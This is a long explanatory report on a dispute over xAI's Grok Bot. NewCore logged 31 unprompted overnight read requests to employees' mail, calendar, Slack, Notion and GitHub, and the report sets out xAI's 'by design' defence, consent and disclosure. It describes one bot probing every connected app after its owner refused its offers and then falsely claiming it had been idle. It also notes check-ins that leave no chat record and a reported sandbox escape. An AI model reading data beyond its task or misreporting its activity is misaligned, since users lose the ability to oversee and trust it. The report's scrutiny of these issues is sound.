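# Grok Bot's background check-ins: xAI's defense and NewCore's criticism

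## What Grok Bot is and how a background check-in works

Grok Bot is an AI agent from xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot. It is a language model that can use software, so it can search a mailbox, edit a document or file a support ticket as well as write answers. One user can run several bots, each with its own name, job and memory, and they keep working when nobody is talking to them.

In November 2026 Ido Hoorvitch, a researcher at the security company NewCore, reported that Grok Bot had tried to read employees' work apps without being asked. xAI's support team replied that these attempts were automatic background check-ins, a built-in part of the product. Hoorvitch mainly objects that xAI barely tells users about the check-ins, never asks them to agree, and gives them no way to turn the check-ins off themselves.

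### The product and how xAI sells it

xAI opened the beta on 11 August 2026. Subscribers to three plans (SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium) could use it from that day, according to xAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026). Cursor makes an AI coding tool, and SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company shortly before, as InfoQ reported in *SpaceXAI Launches Grok Bot for Autonomous AI Agents*. This is why so much of a Grok product carries Cursor's name: the bots run in Cursor's cloud, and administrators manage them from Cursor's dashboard. The maker's own name has moved as well, since xAI is now part of SpaceX, the launch coverage calls it SpaceXAI, and by October its staff were writing SpaceXSI, as Bowie and Hopkinson (2026) do in *Using Grok Bot to detect and respond to incidents*.

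xAI opened Grok Bot to large companies on 3 September with *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026), and the product left beta in November, as the programming blogger Flavio Copes notes in *A deep dive into Grok Bot*. It now comes with a joint subscription that also covers Cursor, Grok and the social network X. xAI's *Meet Grok Bot* lists the price as $30, $100 or $200 a month. Older Cursor plans still include Grok Bot. According to xAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises*, every member of a Cursor Teams plan has it by default, while on the Enterprise plan an administrator has to enable it first.

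Each user gets one virtual machine in the cloud, which keeps its files and browser logins between days. All of that user's bots share it, so Copes points out that a second bot is not isolated from anything the first one can reach. The user chats, reviews work and gives approvals through programs on a laptop or phone, which xAI calls thin clients, while the bots do their work on the cloud computer.

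### Connected apps and whose credentials the bot uses

A bot can access a work app by opening the app's website in the cloud computer's browser or by using a connected app, which is a service the user has linked to Grok Bot. The dispute is about connected apps.

Linking an app takes a minute. Railway, a cloud hosting company, tells its customers to open the Railway page inside Grok Bot, click a button to authenticate, and finish logging in through their own browser. The login uses OAuth, a standard in which a service issues a token (a kind of digital pass) so the user doesn't have to share a password. Every bot on the account can then access the app. In its getting-started guide, xAI suggests linking mail, calendar, chat and documents.

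xAI describes what happens to the token in *Grok Bot security*. Cursor's backend keeps it. When a bot wants something from Gmail, say, it names the operation, the backend makes the call with the token attached, and the model receives only the result. So the model cannot leak a token that it never sees. But the arrangement protects the token and puts no limit on what the bot reads with it. A bot has, with some exceptions for team-managed connections, no identity of its own: it acts as the signed-in employee, and it can never hold more access than that employee has. For someone in sales or human resources that can still be a great deal. eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* (2026) raised the point the day after the launch, noting that such an agent may inherit access to customer records, email and internal applications.

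### MCP and what a gateway does

A bot commonly connects to an app through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. A service that supports MCP runs a server that offers agents a list of named tools, each with a description and the inputs it takes. The agent picks a tool, sends its name and the inputs, and gets data back. A call that searches messages is a read request, which fetches data without changing anything in the app, while a call that sends a message is a write action.

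An MCP gateway is a checkpoint on that path. A company gives the agent the gateway's address instead of the app's, so each call goes to the gateway first. The gateway can log the call, hold it for a person to review, block it or pass it on.

The gateway's position matters more than usual with Grok Bot because, as xAI's security page explains, bots reach remote MCP servers from Cursor's servers. The traffic doesn't leave from the cloud computer or cross the employee's laptop, so monitoring software on the laptop can't catch it. If a company blocks particular sites, the block also covers connected apps. But a list of approved sites for its cloud computers doesn't apply to connected apps unless an administrator turns on a separate switch. A gateway logs an app's calls only if the company has routed the app through it, so it would miss a call that went straight from Cursor's servers to Google.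 The log shows the tool, inputs, time and account, but not why the model made the call.

xAI provides enterprise customers with a log called Action Recording, which covers every tool call and how it ended. It is off by default and leaves out the inputs.

### What starts a turn

A turn is one cycle of the agent's work. The model reads its context, which may include its instructions, memory and the recent conversation, then chooses a next step and may call tools before it finishes. Nearly everything in the dispute depends on what started the turn.

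Grok Bot usually starts work when someone sends it a message. For example, an employee asks what a client decided about Friday's meeting, and the bot searches the mailbox to answer and replies in the chat. According to Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot*, the conversation also shows the bot's tool use, and a further message can redirect a turn that is already under way. The employee may not have foreseen exactly which emails the bot would open, but the request provides a basis for judging what it read.

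A routine runs without a new message from the user, who may be asleep at the time, but it follows an instruction the user wrote in advance. For example, the user can tell the bot to go through the account list every weekday at eight and post the accounts at risk. A routine can also run in response to an event, such as a new Slack message or an incoming email. xAI's *Skills and routines* describes the controls fairly thoroughly. Each routine has a written instruction and a line stating when it runs. The user can pause or delete it, and the app keeps a record of its 20 most recent runs, with the reason for any failure. xAI advises against triggers as broad as every new message, partly because they make the bot more likely to act on something irrelevant.

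A bot can also wake another bot by sending it a message. The second bot handles the message, and the user can see the handoff in the conversation.

According to xAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026), a prompt, a schedule, an event or another bot can start a session. A background check-in might count as scheduled, but the schedule belongs to the platform. The user did not write it, and it does not appear among the user's routines.

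### A check-in from start to finish

Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026) reports NewCore's outline of the sequence, which is the fullest one public. The rough sequence below combines that outline with xAI's account of its own architecture.

In a background check-in, the platform starts a turn on its servers even though no message has arrived and no routine is due. xAI's pages on routines and approvals give no timetable for these check-ins, so it is unclear whether they run on a schedule or something in the bot's recent work triggers them.

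The model then takes in context, as in any other turn, but nobody has asked a question, so the bot has to work out whether there is anything worth offering to do. On its product page, xAI advertises the kind of result it wants with the example of a sales bot that opens the morning by announcing that four accounts renew next month, and that it has already pulled their usage figures and drafted proposals. A bot can hardly come up with that from the chat alone, so it has to look in the apps. Because the search for useful work is open-ended, the bot has a reason to look in any of them.

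During a check-in, Grok Bot calls a connected app, and Cursor's backend supplies the employee's token. A second model, Auto Review, checks actions before they run, including the use of connected apps. It is on by default, but xAI acknowledges in *Approvals, security, and privacy* that most actions run without asking the user. Auto Review also considers what the user has asked for, but in a check-in the user has asked for nothing, so it has less information to use. The bot asks permission before it changes anything in an app, according to Ubergizmo, but by then it has already read from the app.

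Finally, if the bot has something to say, it sends a chat message offering help. Otherwise, the turn ends without a message.

In this invented example, an account manager has linked Gmail and Notion to a bot and on Tuesday asks it to draft a renewal proposal for a client. The bot delivers the draft, and the account manager sends it. At 9:40 on Wednesday evening, while the account manager's laptop is closed, the platform starts a check-in. The context still contains Tuesday's work, and the model calls Gmail's search tool to check whether the client has replied, using the client's name and the past two days as inputs. This call is the read request. Gmail receives it with a valid token for the account manager's mailbox and returns any matches. If the client has replied, the bot posts a message offering to draft an answer. If there are no matches, it posts nothing, and the account manager opens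 the chat on Thursday to find Tuesday's conversation unchanged, even though the bot has searched the mailbox.

The model, the token and the connection to Gmail are all on the server side, and the laptop only displays the chat, so the bot can keep working while the laptop is shut. Cursor tells users that closing the app does not stop work in the cloud, which is plainly what they want for a long task they have handed over. It also means that an employee cannot assume the bot is idle because the screen is dark.

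Ubergizmo reports that a check-in leaves no record in the chat window or its history. This is harder to explain from the documentation, because a conversation normally shows tool activity. The most likely reason is that a check-in is meant to produce a message, and the app shows the user only that message, not the search that led to it. When the search finds nothing, there is no message to show. This might also explain why the bot denies having done anything when a user asks. If the check-in never enters the conversation, a bot that answers from the conversation would have no record of it, and its denial would be false but not a deliberate lie. This is a guess about the design, and xAI has not published the details needed to confirm it or rule it out.

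### What xAI has confirmed and what NewCore inferred

xAI's support team has confirmed the central fact, that the platform runs background check-ins automatically and that they are there by design. xAI's documentation confirms most of the machinery around them: the servers that make the calls, the stored tokens, the bot acting as the employee. It also refers to approval requests from "other background work", separately from routines and incoming messages, so xAI plainly recognises work that neither of those started. The "proactive messages" setting, which arrived on 12 November and lets team administrators stop the check-ins, fits the same picture, since a platform can only switch off in one place what it starts itself.

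The link between the check-ins and the apps is less well documented. The documentation and changelog mention check-ins and background wakes but, Ubergizmo reports, do not state that these access connected apps. The evidence that they do is NewCore's record of 31 requests in five days and the support team's answer when NewCore asked about them. That answer makes it hard to attribute the requests to a stray routine or a forgotten instruction.

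NewCore is inferring what happens inside the turn. An outside company can see that a request arrived, that nobody had asked for it and that the chat stayed empty, but it can't see the model deciding whether to check a mailbox or the instruction xAI gives the model at the start of a check-in. The inference is reasonable because agents of this type generally work this way and nothing xAI has published contradicts it. xAI knows how often check-ins run, what context they draw on and how the bot chooses which app to open, and it could publish these details.

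## What NewCore recorded in five days

NewCore sells software that controls what AI agents can access inside a company. Two of its employees had Grok Bots that connected to apps through NewCore's MCP gateway. Over five days, the two bots sent 31 read requests that nobody had asked for to email, calendar, Slack, Notion and GitHub. Some arrived at night, and some while the employee's laptop was closed. The gateway blocked all 31, so none returned any data.

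### Three minutes to approve

The gateway held each request and alerted the bot's owner (the employee whose account the bot was using), who had three minutes to approve it. If the owner didn't, the request expired without reaching the app. All 31 requests expired.

Silence therefore counted as a refusal, which matters for a request in the middle of the night, when the owner is unlikely to see an alert within three minutes. Without a gateway, the read would probably have succeeded while the same employee slept. The gateway prevented harm here, but most Grok Bot users don't have one.

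Some of the coverage got the outcome wrong. The French developer site Developpez.com ran its report under the headline *Des bots Grok installés sur les ordinateurs des employés* ("Grok bots installed on employees' computers"), which goes on to claim that the bots accessed data in calendars, emails, Slack and GitHub. The bots requested that data but did not get it, and they run in the cloud, so nobody installed them on employees' computers. The summary under the headline is more careful, referring to 31 requests. In a report for the Israeli news site ynet, *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים* ("Three Israeli studies, a string of failures"), Raphael Kahan (2026) correctly wrote that the agents "tried" to reach mail and calendars.

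All 31 requests were reads. Ubergizmo put "unapproved actions" in its headline, which is defensible if an attempt to read counts as an action, but many readers will picture a bot sending or deleting something.

### What the number 31 measures

The two bots made 31 requests in five days, or about three per bot per day. That average is a poor measure of how often the platform starts a check-in, because one check-in can produce several requests. At one point the second bot tried every app it had ever been connected to, which accounts for a good part of its total. The 31 requests therefore probably came from far fewer than 31 check-ins.

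The gateway also affected the number of requests it counted. When an agent searches a mailbox and gets results, it will often open some of the messages, and each one requires another request. When the search times out, the agent may try again, move to another app or give up. The same two bots might have made more or fewer requests with unobstructed access to the apps.

For the two accounts, 31 is also a minimum, because the gateway would have missed anything the bots read through a cloud computer's browser.

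The conclusion that these requests were unprompted depends on what the two employees knew they had asked for and set up, together with the support team's reply. The gateway's log can't settle the question, and the hour is weak evidence, since a user's own routine can run at three in the morning and an employee with a closed laptop may still be typing on a phone. For one of the bots, there is also the fact that its owner had just turned down the kind of arrangement that might otherwise explain the requests.

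### The second bot

This bot offered four times to take on recurring work for its owner, who declined each time. The bot then promised to stop offering. About 15 hours later, it sent read requests to every app it had ever been connected to. When asked afterwards what it had been doing, it replied that it had been idle.

xAI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026), published on 2 November, advertises bots that "recognize work that needs to be done and offer to take it on". NewCore contacted Grok Bot support two days later. If it had finished its five days of recording by then, the recording must have begun before the 1.0 release, and the check-ins would be older than the announcement that promoted them.

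Recurring work in Grok Bot normally runs as a routine. The owner had declined four times to create a routine that could have explained the burst of activity 15 hours later. An older routine might still have been running, but one that touches every app on the account would be unusual, and the owner would presumably remember it. The breadth of the requests better fits a check-in's open-ended search.

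The bot did not literally break its promise. It had promised to stop offering, and 15 hours later it looked but made no offer. Few owners would accept such a literal reading, though.

The bot searches the apps to find something to offer, so an owner who has just heard that the offers will stop would naturally assume the searching will stop too.

The likely explanation is that the promise was text the model produced in a chat, while the platform starts check-ins by itself. Ubergizmo reports that users cannot stop check-ins through chat prompts. The promise might have affected whether the bot posted an offer at the end of a check-in, but it had no effect on whether the check-in began.

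### Refused offers or an order to stop

Reports of this episode disagree about what the owner told the bot. Ubergizmo writes that Grok Bot "ignores user commands to stop", and the French headline makes the same claim. Kahan writes that the agents tried to access mail and calendars even after users had refused.

A bot that carries on after someone orders it to stop acting has a more serious fault than one that carries on after someone turns down its offer of help, because turning down help doesn't tell the bot whether it may look at the mailbox.

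The detailed sequence supports the milder version. The owner refused four times and the bot promised to stop offering, but the sequence includes no instruction about the apps. Kahan's wording is compatible with this. The stronger wording could be a shortened version of the separate point that chat messages can't switch check-ins off. The owner's last refusal may also have been blunter than "declined" suggests, since a promise to stop offering sounds like a reply to someone who has said "stop". Unless the exact messages show otherwise, the evidence supports saying that the bot went looking in its owner's apps after the owner had refused its offers, but not that it defied an order to leave the apps alone.

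### Why the false answer need not be concealment

The bot's claim to have been idle was untrue, but NewCore does not read it as a sign that the bot knew what it had done. The calls were missing from both the chat history and the logs, so the bot had no record of them when the owner asked. Several reports describe the claim as a denial, a word that suggests the bot did know.

This is a reasonable inference. The bot mistakenly treated an empty record as proof that nothing had happened, when it could accurately have said, "I have no record of any activity."

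Giving the bot a record of the calls and asking the question again could be a fairly simple way to tell the two explanations apart. If it then acknowledged the calls, it would have been ignorant of them the first time, but continued denial would be harder to excuse. Without such a test, the missing records are enough to explain the denial, though they don't rule out concealment.

All 31 requests in NewCore's record timed out. Software sometimes records less about failed calls than successful ones, so a check-in that fetched an email might show up somewhere that these did not. The requests are therefore evidence only about failed reads, though Ubergizmo describes the absence of any chat record as a general feature of check-ins.

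The bot's motives make little practical difference to its owner. An employee who wants to know what the bot did overnight can't find out by asking it. The summary on Developpez.com, which is more sober than its headline, describes the bot's account of its own actions as unreliable. The owner in this case could contradict the bot only because the gateway had kept a separate record.

### How far to trust the evidence

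NewCore has an obvious commercial interest in the finding. It launched its platform in June 2026 after raising $66 million. SiliconANGLE's *NewCore launches security-first identities for AI agents* (2026) reports the company's argument that existing identity systems, the software that decides who can log in to what, are ill-equipped for millions of AI agents working alongside people. According to The Next Web's *NewCore raises $66m to give AI agents a corporate identity*, the funding valued the company at $300 million, and it aims to compete with Microsoft and Okta. An agent that goes through an employee's apps at night under the employee's own name, until a gateway catches it, is a close to ideal example for NewCore to use in selling its product.

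That is a good reason to be careful with the framing, but a weaker reason to doubt that the requests happened, because xAI's support team explained them as a product feature rather than disputing them. The firms most likely to notice this behaviour are also the ones that sell tools for detecting it. A customer without a gateway would have seen an unchanged chat window and had nothing to report.

The small sample is a bigger limitation. Two bots at one company show that Grok Bot can do this, but they give no useful estimate of how often it happens across other customers, which apps it usually tries, or whether a busy bot does it less than one with little to do. NewCore's staff may also be unusual users. People at a security company might link many apps to a bot to see what it does with them, and a bot with many connections and few tasks could search most widely. The story of the refused offers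 is well documented, but it is an anecdote from only one of the two bots.

Kahan's article discusses NewCore's work alongside two other recent studies by Israeli security companies, but the three deal with different problems. Profero found that a single malicious command could let an attacker break out of Grok Bot's isolated environment and gain full control of the server. It reported the flaw on 24 August, and more than 75 days later it was still open. Claroc studied Grok Build, xAI's tool for making apps, and found that 35,578 of 37,571 active apps were open to anyone without a password. Both findings are relevant to how carefully xAI builds its products, but neither involves a bot that starts reading on its own, so neither replicates NewCore's result.

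A researcher could replicate the test inexpensively by linking a bot to test accounts filled with invented mail and documents, putting a logging gateway in front of them, creating no routines and leaving the bot alone for a week or two. Letting the requests through this time would show what the bot reads after a first search succeeds, and whether a successful read appears in the chat history. The researcher could then switch off proactive messages and repeat the test. If the requests stopped, that would be much stronger evidence linking them to the check-ins than the time of night or the state of anyone's laptop.

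## xAI's case that the check-ins are part of the product

NewCore reported the requests to Grok Bot support on 4 November 2026, and support answered the next day. It described them as automatic background check-ins, in which the bot periodically searches the services it can access for tasks to offer before the user asks. It also said there was no setting to turn them off.

This explanation is short, so anyone judging xAI's case has to fill it out. Some of the material comes from xAI's support reply, its launch advertising for Grok Bot, and its rule that bots ask before they change anything. The rest are arguments a defender could add. They are not xAI's stated position, though some are better than anything the company has put forward.

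### What the company has said

Support said that the bot looks in the user's apps during check-ins to find work to offer. The documentation mentions check-ins but does not connect them to the apps. The word "periodically" also suggests a timer, though the interval is unknown.

The idea that Grok Bot should act without being asked predates the complaint that support was answering in November. Twelve weeks earlier, SpaceXAI had launched Grok Bot as a team of agents that "keep working 24/7". A customer could easily take that phrase to mean that a job handed over at five in the afternoon will carry on into the evening, and the launch post explains the cloud computer in those terms, as a way to keep jobs from stalling when the user steps away. But further down, xAI also promised that bots would become more proactive over time, "picking up work before you need to ask", by following up on threads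 the user had dropped and nudging stalled handoffs.

The check-ins are more modest than this promise because the bot is supposed to offer work, not simply begin it. But they also go further, because they are on by default and Support's explanation doesn't make them depend on the user's trust. The launch post presents initiative as something that grows with familiarity. It quotes an operations employee who used to check on the bots every 15 minutes and gradually stopped, an example in which the user decides how much to trust the bot.

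The other part of xAI's defense on record is the rule about changes, which Ubergizmo reports. xAI's launch promise that bots "only come back when something needs your approval" was looser, because it didn't specify what needs approval.

Still, the company does seem to take the distinction between reading and writing seriously. Cursor's *Grok Bot use cases* advises customers to start each bot on work that involves only reading and preparing, review the result, and then add actions. It says sending, publishing and purchasing should still require approval. *How SpaceXSI is using Grok Bot to scale customer support* (SpaceXSI, 2026) describes similar precautions in the company's own customer support. At first the bot handled tickets as though it owned them, but it could only leave internal notes, and a person had to approve every write action.

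This is a sensible precaution, because the bot should not email a client while the employee is asleep. But it doesn't answer NewCore's complaint, because all 31 requests were reads. In Cursor's guide, a person chooses what the bot will read. The first example asks for research on 25 accounts in a particular view of a customer database. The guide also recommends giving a bot a repeatable outcome to own rather than a loose category of questions, and "find something useful to offer" is a very loose task.

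### A bot has to look before it can offer

The best argument for the check-ins is that a bot can't offer timely help without first looking in the apps. The user's needs change while the user is away, so the bot has to read something before the user has made a request that would justify it.

xAI's example of the dropped thread makes this more convincing than it may sound. Suppose a client promised to send a signed contract by Monday and hasn't, and the account manager has forgotten about it. The account manager can't ask the bot to chase the contract, because forgetting it is the whole problem. A routine that runs whenever an email arrives wouldn't help either, since the trouble is that no email has arrived. Somebody has to go and look. A user could set up a daily routine for this, but only after foreseeing that contracts might go missing, and part of what xAI is selling is that users don't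 have to think of everything in advance. In the launch post an employee praises Grok Bot because there were "no automations to set up".

If that is right, a rule that an agent should never open an app without a fresh instruction would remove something that many customers may want and that xAI has openly advertised. This counts against such a rule, but it gives much less support to the particular way xAI built the check-ins.

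xAI's case doesn't explain why the bots search so widely. A bot that drafts renewal proposals has a reason to look at the client's emails and the account list, but little reason to look at GitHub. One of NewCore's two bots tried every app it had ever been connected to. xAI could limit a check-in to the apps that a bot has recently used for its job, or let the owner choose them, and the bot would still find the missing contract.

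The argument also doesn't explain why the chat shows no trace of a check-in. The bot would be just as proactive if a line in the chat stated that it had searched Gmail and found nothing. With many bots, such lines could clutter the conversation, but Grok Bot already keeps a separate list of recent runs for routines, and xAI could do the same for check-ins.

The argument also assumes that the user wants offers, which is a fair guess about a new user but a worse one about the owner who had turned down four. In xAI's favour, those were offers to take on recurring work, and someone who refused them all could still welcome a warning about a missed deadline.

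### The user linked the apps

A defender can also argue that the user already gave permission by linking the app. Grok Bot has access to a mailbox only because the user connected it, and a check-in uses that access without stealing a password or getting around a control.

Ordinary software offers some support for xAI's case. A phone's mail app uses a stored login to fetch new messages all night, and the phone's owner doesn't regard each fetch as an intrusion. Calendar apps refresh themselves in the same way. A defender might ask why an agent should need a new login each time when these apps can keep using one the user granted once.

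When NewCore's gateway asked for approval of each request, all 31 requests expired. The owners had so little time to respond that the expiries are as good evidence that approving every read is incompatible with background work as they are that the owners did not want the reads, which is how critics may see them. Even in the daytime, someone who has to approve dozens of harmless searches will probably start approving them without looking, and the prompts will then protect very little.

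This last point counts only against asking every time. xAI could ask once, when the user links an app, whether the bot may also look there on its own initiative. The contract example would work just as well, and the user would face one extra question. The user may have already given that permission by linking the app, but that depends on what they agreed to at the time, which a valid token alone can't show.

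xAI has not spelled this argument out in the reported exchange. The nearest thing to it is a brief onboarding message about the bot working in connected apps while the user is away. It is a natural argument for the company to make, but it would commit xAI to the view that linking an app permits reading at any hour and for any purpose the platform considers helpful. The company may not want to put it that broadly.

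### The comparison with a human assistant

xAI constantly describes its bots as colleagues. The launch post calls them teammates and tells users to message them like a colleague. It describes employees who run a chief-of-staff bot over a set of specialists for the inbox, expenses, recruiting and so on. Someone who hires a human assistant to manage an inbox expects the assistant to open it every morning without being told, and would soon be annoyed by one who waited for instructions. A defender can fairly say that Grok Bot's check-ins are the same habit in software.

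This seems right for a bot whose job is to manage an inbox, but the comparison gets weaker as the job gets narrower. A colleague who borrowed a login to draft one proposal would not normally look through the lender's calendar, notes and code that night for other work to do. If they did, having a working login would be a poor excuse.

A human assistant can also say what they read. If the boss asks on Thursday what the assistant was doing on Wednesday evening, the assistant can acceptably answer, "I went through your mail but there was nothing urgent." The bot that told its owner it had been idle may not have been lying, but it didn't give the kind of answer that makes the human arrangement tolerable. The comparison therefore helps xAI defend unasked reading in general, but the check-ins were less open than a human assistant would be expected to be.

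### What changes if it is a feature

Support says the platform starts check-ins on purpose. If so, the requests in NewCore's log did not come from a malfunction or from a rogue model acting against its maker's intentions, the two most alarming explanations. The model may well have chosen which apps to open, but xAI had started the turn and told it to find something to offer.

NewCore doesn't dispute that the check-ins are part of the product. According to Ubergizmo, NewCore says the behavior comes from the core design, so there is no conventional bug to patch. The two sides disagree about whether xAI should have built the product this way and what it owed users when it did.

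xAI's explanation means that it can defend the check-ins but can't call them an accident, because it chose to build them and switch them on by default. A company can apologise for a bug, fix it and reasonably ask people to judge it by the speed of the fix. xAI can do this for the flaw that Profero found in the bot's isolated environment, since closing it removes nothing that xAI sells.

xAI's claim that the check-ins are part of the product also makes NewCore's small sample more informative. A fault might have affected only the two bots in the sample, both at one company. A built-in feature presumably runs for other customers too, so it is hard to treat the episode as peculiar to two accounts.

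"Feature" may not cover everything that happened, however. Support was explaining why the calls took place, and did not specify which parts of the behavior xAI intended. xAI could have intended the check-ins and still made mistakes in them, for instance by giving the bot no record of its own calls or by letting a check-in reach apps unrelated to the bot's work. xAI could fix such defects without giving up proactive help.

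### How much weight support's reply can bear

The public knows of xAI's reply because NewCore, its critic, published the exchange. NewCore chose what to publish, and "by design" suits a company that sells gateways, because customers can't expect a patch for behavior xAI intended. But the reply also made for a less dramatic story than a vulnerability or an agent out of control would have, so it seems unlikely that NewCore invented it.

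It is less clear who wrote the answer NewCore received. The company has rebuilt its support operation around Grok Bot. According to SpaceXSI, tickets rose by 175 percent after the xAI and Cursor support teams combined, and the company avoided hiring perhaps 200 people by using the bot. Bowie and Hopkinson mention that the support team uses a "Support Bot" to communicate with customers. The answer may therefore have come from a person, a bot, or a bot with a person checking its work.

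The reply's value as evidence depends on who wrote it and how they reached their explanation. An engineer who had traced NewCore's 31 requests could confirm that check-ins produced them, but a support agent, human or not, who matched the complaint to an internal help page could only offer the most plausible explanation. The "proactive messages" setting is better evidence that the check-ins exist, but it doesn't show where those 31 requests came from.

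Ubergizmo reported on 23 November that xAI representatives had not responded to requests for comment. Their silence does not mean that xAI accepts NewCore's criticism, but without a public statement, this report relies on a support ticket for the company's position on a feature that reads people's mail. xAI has left the check-ins on by default, which suggests that it still considers them right for most customers.

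## Whether users were told and whether they agreed

NewCore published its findings on Tuesday 17 November 2026, according to Le Fil IA's *Le bot Grok a mené des actions non autorisées* (2026). Ido Hoorvitch, whose surname also appears as "Horowitz", argued that the requests resulted from xAI's design of Grok Bot, so there was no conventional bug to patch. His argument clears xAI of the usual charge against a software company, that its product has a bug, but it also makes the complaint harder to answer because xAI can't resolve it with a patch.

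A patch protects even users who have never heard of the bug. A company won't patch behavior it wants, so users have to decide for themselves whether to accept it, and they can't do that if they don't know about it. Ordinary security checks don't help them much either, because nobody broke in. The bots used valid tokens and requested nothing the employee couldn't see. The remaining question is whether employees knew their bots would do this and chose to let them. Hoorvitch says xAI gave them very little warning and never asked for their consent.

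The argument needs another premise, because users don't expect to approve everything software does by design. Grok Bot underlines misspelled words by default, as xAI's *Settings and notifications* explains, and it would be unreasonable to require consent for that. A company has to do more than turn a feature on by default when the feature would surprise a reasonable user and the user would care. Most people care who reads their mail. Whether the check-ins would surprise them depends largely on what xAI had told them.

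Notice, disclosure and consent are separate things. A user has had notice if xAI put some message about background activity where that user was likely to see it. Disclosure requires that the user learn the facts that bear on the decision, in this case that the bot starts work without being asked and reads connected apps when it does. To consent, a user who knows those facts has to do something that means yes, while being free to say no. A company can give notice but disclose very little, or disclose everything in a manual without any customer having agreed.

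### The onboarding message

Grok Bot shows new users a brief message during onboarding. Ubergizmo's paraphrase is that the bot continues working while the user is away and interacts with connected apps. The message scrolls off the screen "quickly", and the user can continue without confirming anything. Ubergizmo doesn't report how long the message stays visible, but the exact time wouldn't settle much, because whether users read it also depends on whether they know it matters.

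This counts as notice. The message appears inside the product, at the start, which is a better place than deep in a privacy policy. If the chat fills up and the message scrolls out of view, a user can presumably scroll back to it.

It discloses much less. Like the launch promise of bots that work 24/7, it brings to mind a job the employee has already handed over, such as a report. Both halves of the message fit that case, since the bot works on the report overnight and opens the mailbox to do so. They fit a check-in too, but the message gives the employee no reason to think of one. (The verb matters a good deal here, and "continues" is Ubergizmo's. If xAI's own sentence has the bot "finding work" while the user is away, the message is better than it sounds.)

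A user who fully believed the message could have predicted that the bot would send requests to Gmail and Slack at night, with the laptop closed. They could hardly have predicted that, when it had nothing to do and its owner had just turned down its offers, the bot would try every app it had ever been connected to.

A better message could have taken 21 words: "Even when you haven't given it any work, your bot will sometimes look through your connected apps for things to offer." That might have put some people off, which would be a commercial reason to leave it out, but xAI may simply not have thought about it.

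The message can also appear days before users make the decision that matters, which is whether to log in to Gmail and grant access. According to the setup guide from Mem0, which makes memory software for AI agents, new users pick the apps they want before they create a bot, but this doesn't fully authorize the apps and only determines which connection prompts Grok Bot offers later. The message may have scrolled away by the time users connect Gmail, and Ubergizmo's account doesn't mention it appearing again then.

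Some users may never have seen the notice shown during onboarding. xAI has not published the date when check-ins began. If xAI added them in an update, anyone who had set up a bot in August would have had no reason to go through onboarding again, and might have learned of them only from a line in the changelog.

### What the documentation covers

According to Ubergizmo, the documentation and changelog mention check-ins but not their access to apps. The four pages where a user would most naturally look (approvals, routines, settings and frequently asked questions) don't mention check-ins at all, but the harsher criticism that the documentation never mentions them is too strong. In both versions of the criticism, xAI did not disclose that check-ins read from apps, which is the point that matters most to Hoorvitch's case.

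xAI has edited all four of those pages since NewCore contacted support on 4 November. In xAI's *Frequently asked questions*, which the company last updated on 12 November, users learn that closing the laptop "does not stop a background turn or routine". So a background turn is apparently something other than a routine, but xAI doesn't explain what. Later on the same page it discusses approvals for work "that started without you", and gives two examples: a routine and a message from another bot. A check-in would have been an obvious third.

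xAI updated the settings page a day later, again without mentioning check-ins. That page does describe something else that happens by default while the user is away, which is the desktop app's habit of updating itself. xAI explains that the app installs an update and restarts only if the screen is locked or the screensaver is running, the computer has been idle for at least ten minutes, and Grok Bot isn't busy. This is a good piece of disclosure. A user who reads it knows what will happen, when, and under which conditions. xAI has published nothing comparable about a bot searching the same user's email.

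xAI then edited the routines page on 19 November, two days after NewCore went public. The page still describes only work that somebody asked for in advance. The most recent of the four edits, on 23 November, was to the approvals page, where xAI promises that certain emails will wait as drafts until the user presses Send, including those that come from a routine, an incoming message or "other work you didn't start". xAI had evidently considered how to stop work that users don't start from sending email in their name, but it still didn't say what that work was.

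The dates show that somebody edited these pages, but not what they changed, and an edit might only have corrected a price or added a button. Still, each edit came after support had explained the check-ins to NewCore, and could easily have included a sentence about them.

Earlier pages don't show that users were told about check-ins either. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), a log of changes to xAI's documentation, dates the first Grok Bot pages to launch day, 11 August, and lists their subjects as messaging, approvals, connectors and routines. In *Grok Bot*, an overview published around then, xAI told users that bots "keep you updated of their actions in the conversation". If check-ins were already running, that statement was misleading, because they leave no record in the chat. Even if xAI added them later, a user who had relied on the statement would have kept assuming that an empty conversation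 meant the bot had done nothing.

The same overview advises people to review the approvals page before they grant access to sensitive systems. That page currently covers approval cards, saved passwords and shared computers, but it doesn't explain check-ins. Cursor's guide says that a direct message takes priority over "background work" but doesn't explain what that work is.

xAI's *Use Cases* comes closest to real disclosure. It says that once a user has connected mail, calendar, chat and documents, "every Bot you run can read and work in them". This makes clear that bots can read the connected material and that one connection serves every bot on the account. But the sentence doesn't say that bots will use this access in the background to check whether there is anything to do, which a user who granted it would still want to know.

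The name of the "proactive messages" setting gives administrators one further clue, but it describes the offer of help that the user sees. An administrator could easily leave the setting on as a matter of preference, without realising that the messages depend on searches of employees' apps.

### Whether the advertising fills the gap

xAI's best reply, though the company has not made it in public, would be that users should read the onboarding message together with everything else they had heard about the product. The message covers the bot working in connected apps while the user is away. The advertising supplies the missing initiative, since xAI's launch post and the announcement of version 1.0 both promised bots that don't wait for a request. Anyone who put these statements together would have a fair description of a check-in.

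The reply is somewhat persuasive. xAI did not hide that its bots would take the initiative, since the launch post's phrase "before you need to ask" is hard to read as a promise to finish a job the user has already assigned. A customer who had read the post would have a weak case for complaining about an unrequested offer of help.

But a customer could accept all of that and still not expect the searches, because a reader of the advertising learns that offers will come but not where the bot will look for them. The launch post's examples of initiative include dropped threads, stalled handoffs, and picking work back up from previous conversations. A bot could do a fair amount of this from its own chats and memory. It might remember that the user meant to send a proposal on Friday and ask on Monday whether that happened, without opening any apps.

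xAI's documentation also pointed curious readers in another direction. At launch, someone who wanted to know what "proactive" meant in practice could have turned to xAI's overview and found the word in the phrase "proactive routine", which is something users create by showing a bot a process, correcting its work and asking it to repeat it. On that reading a proactive bot acts early because its owner told it to.

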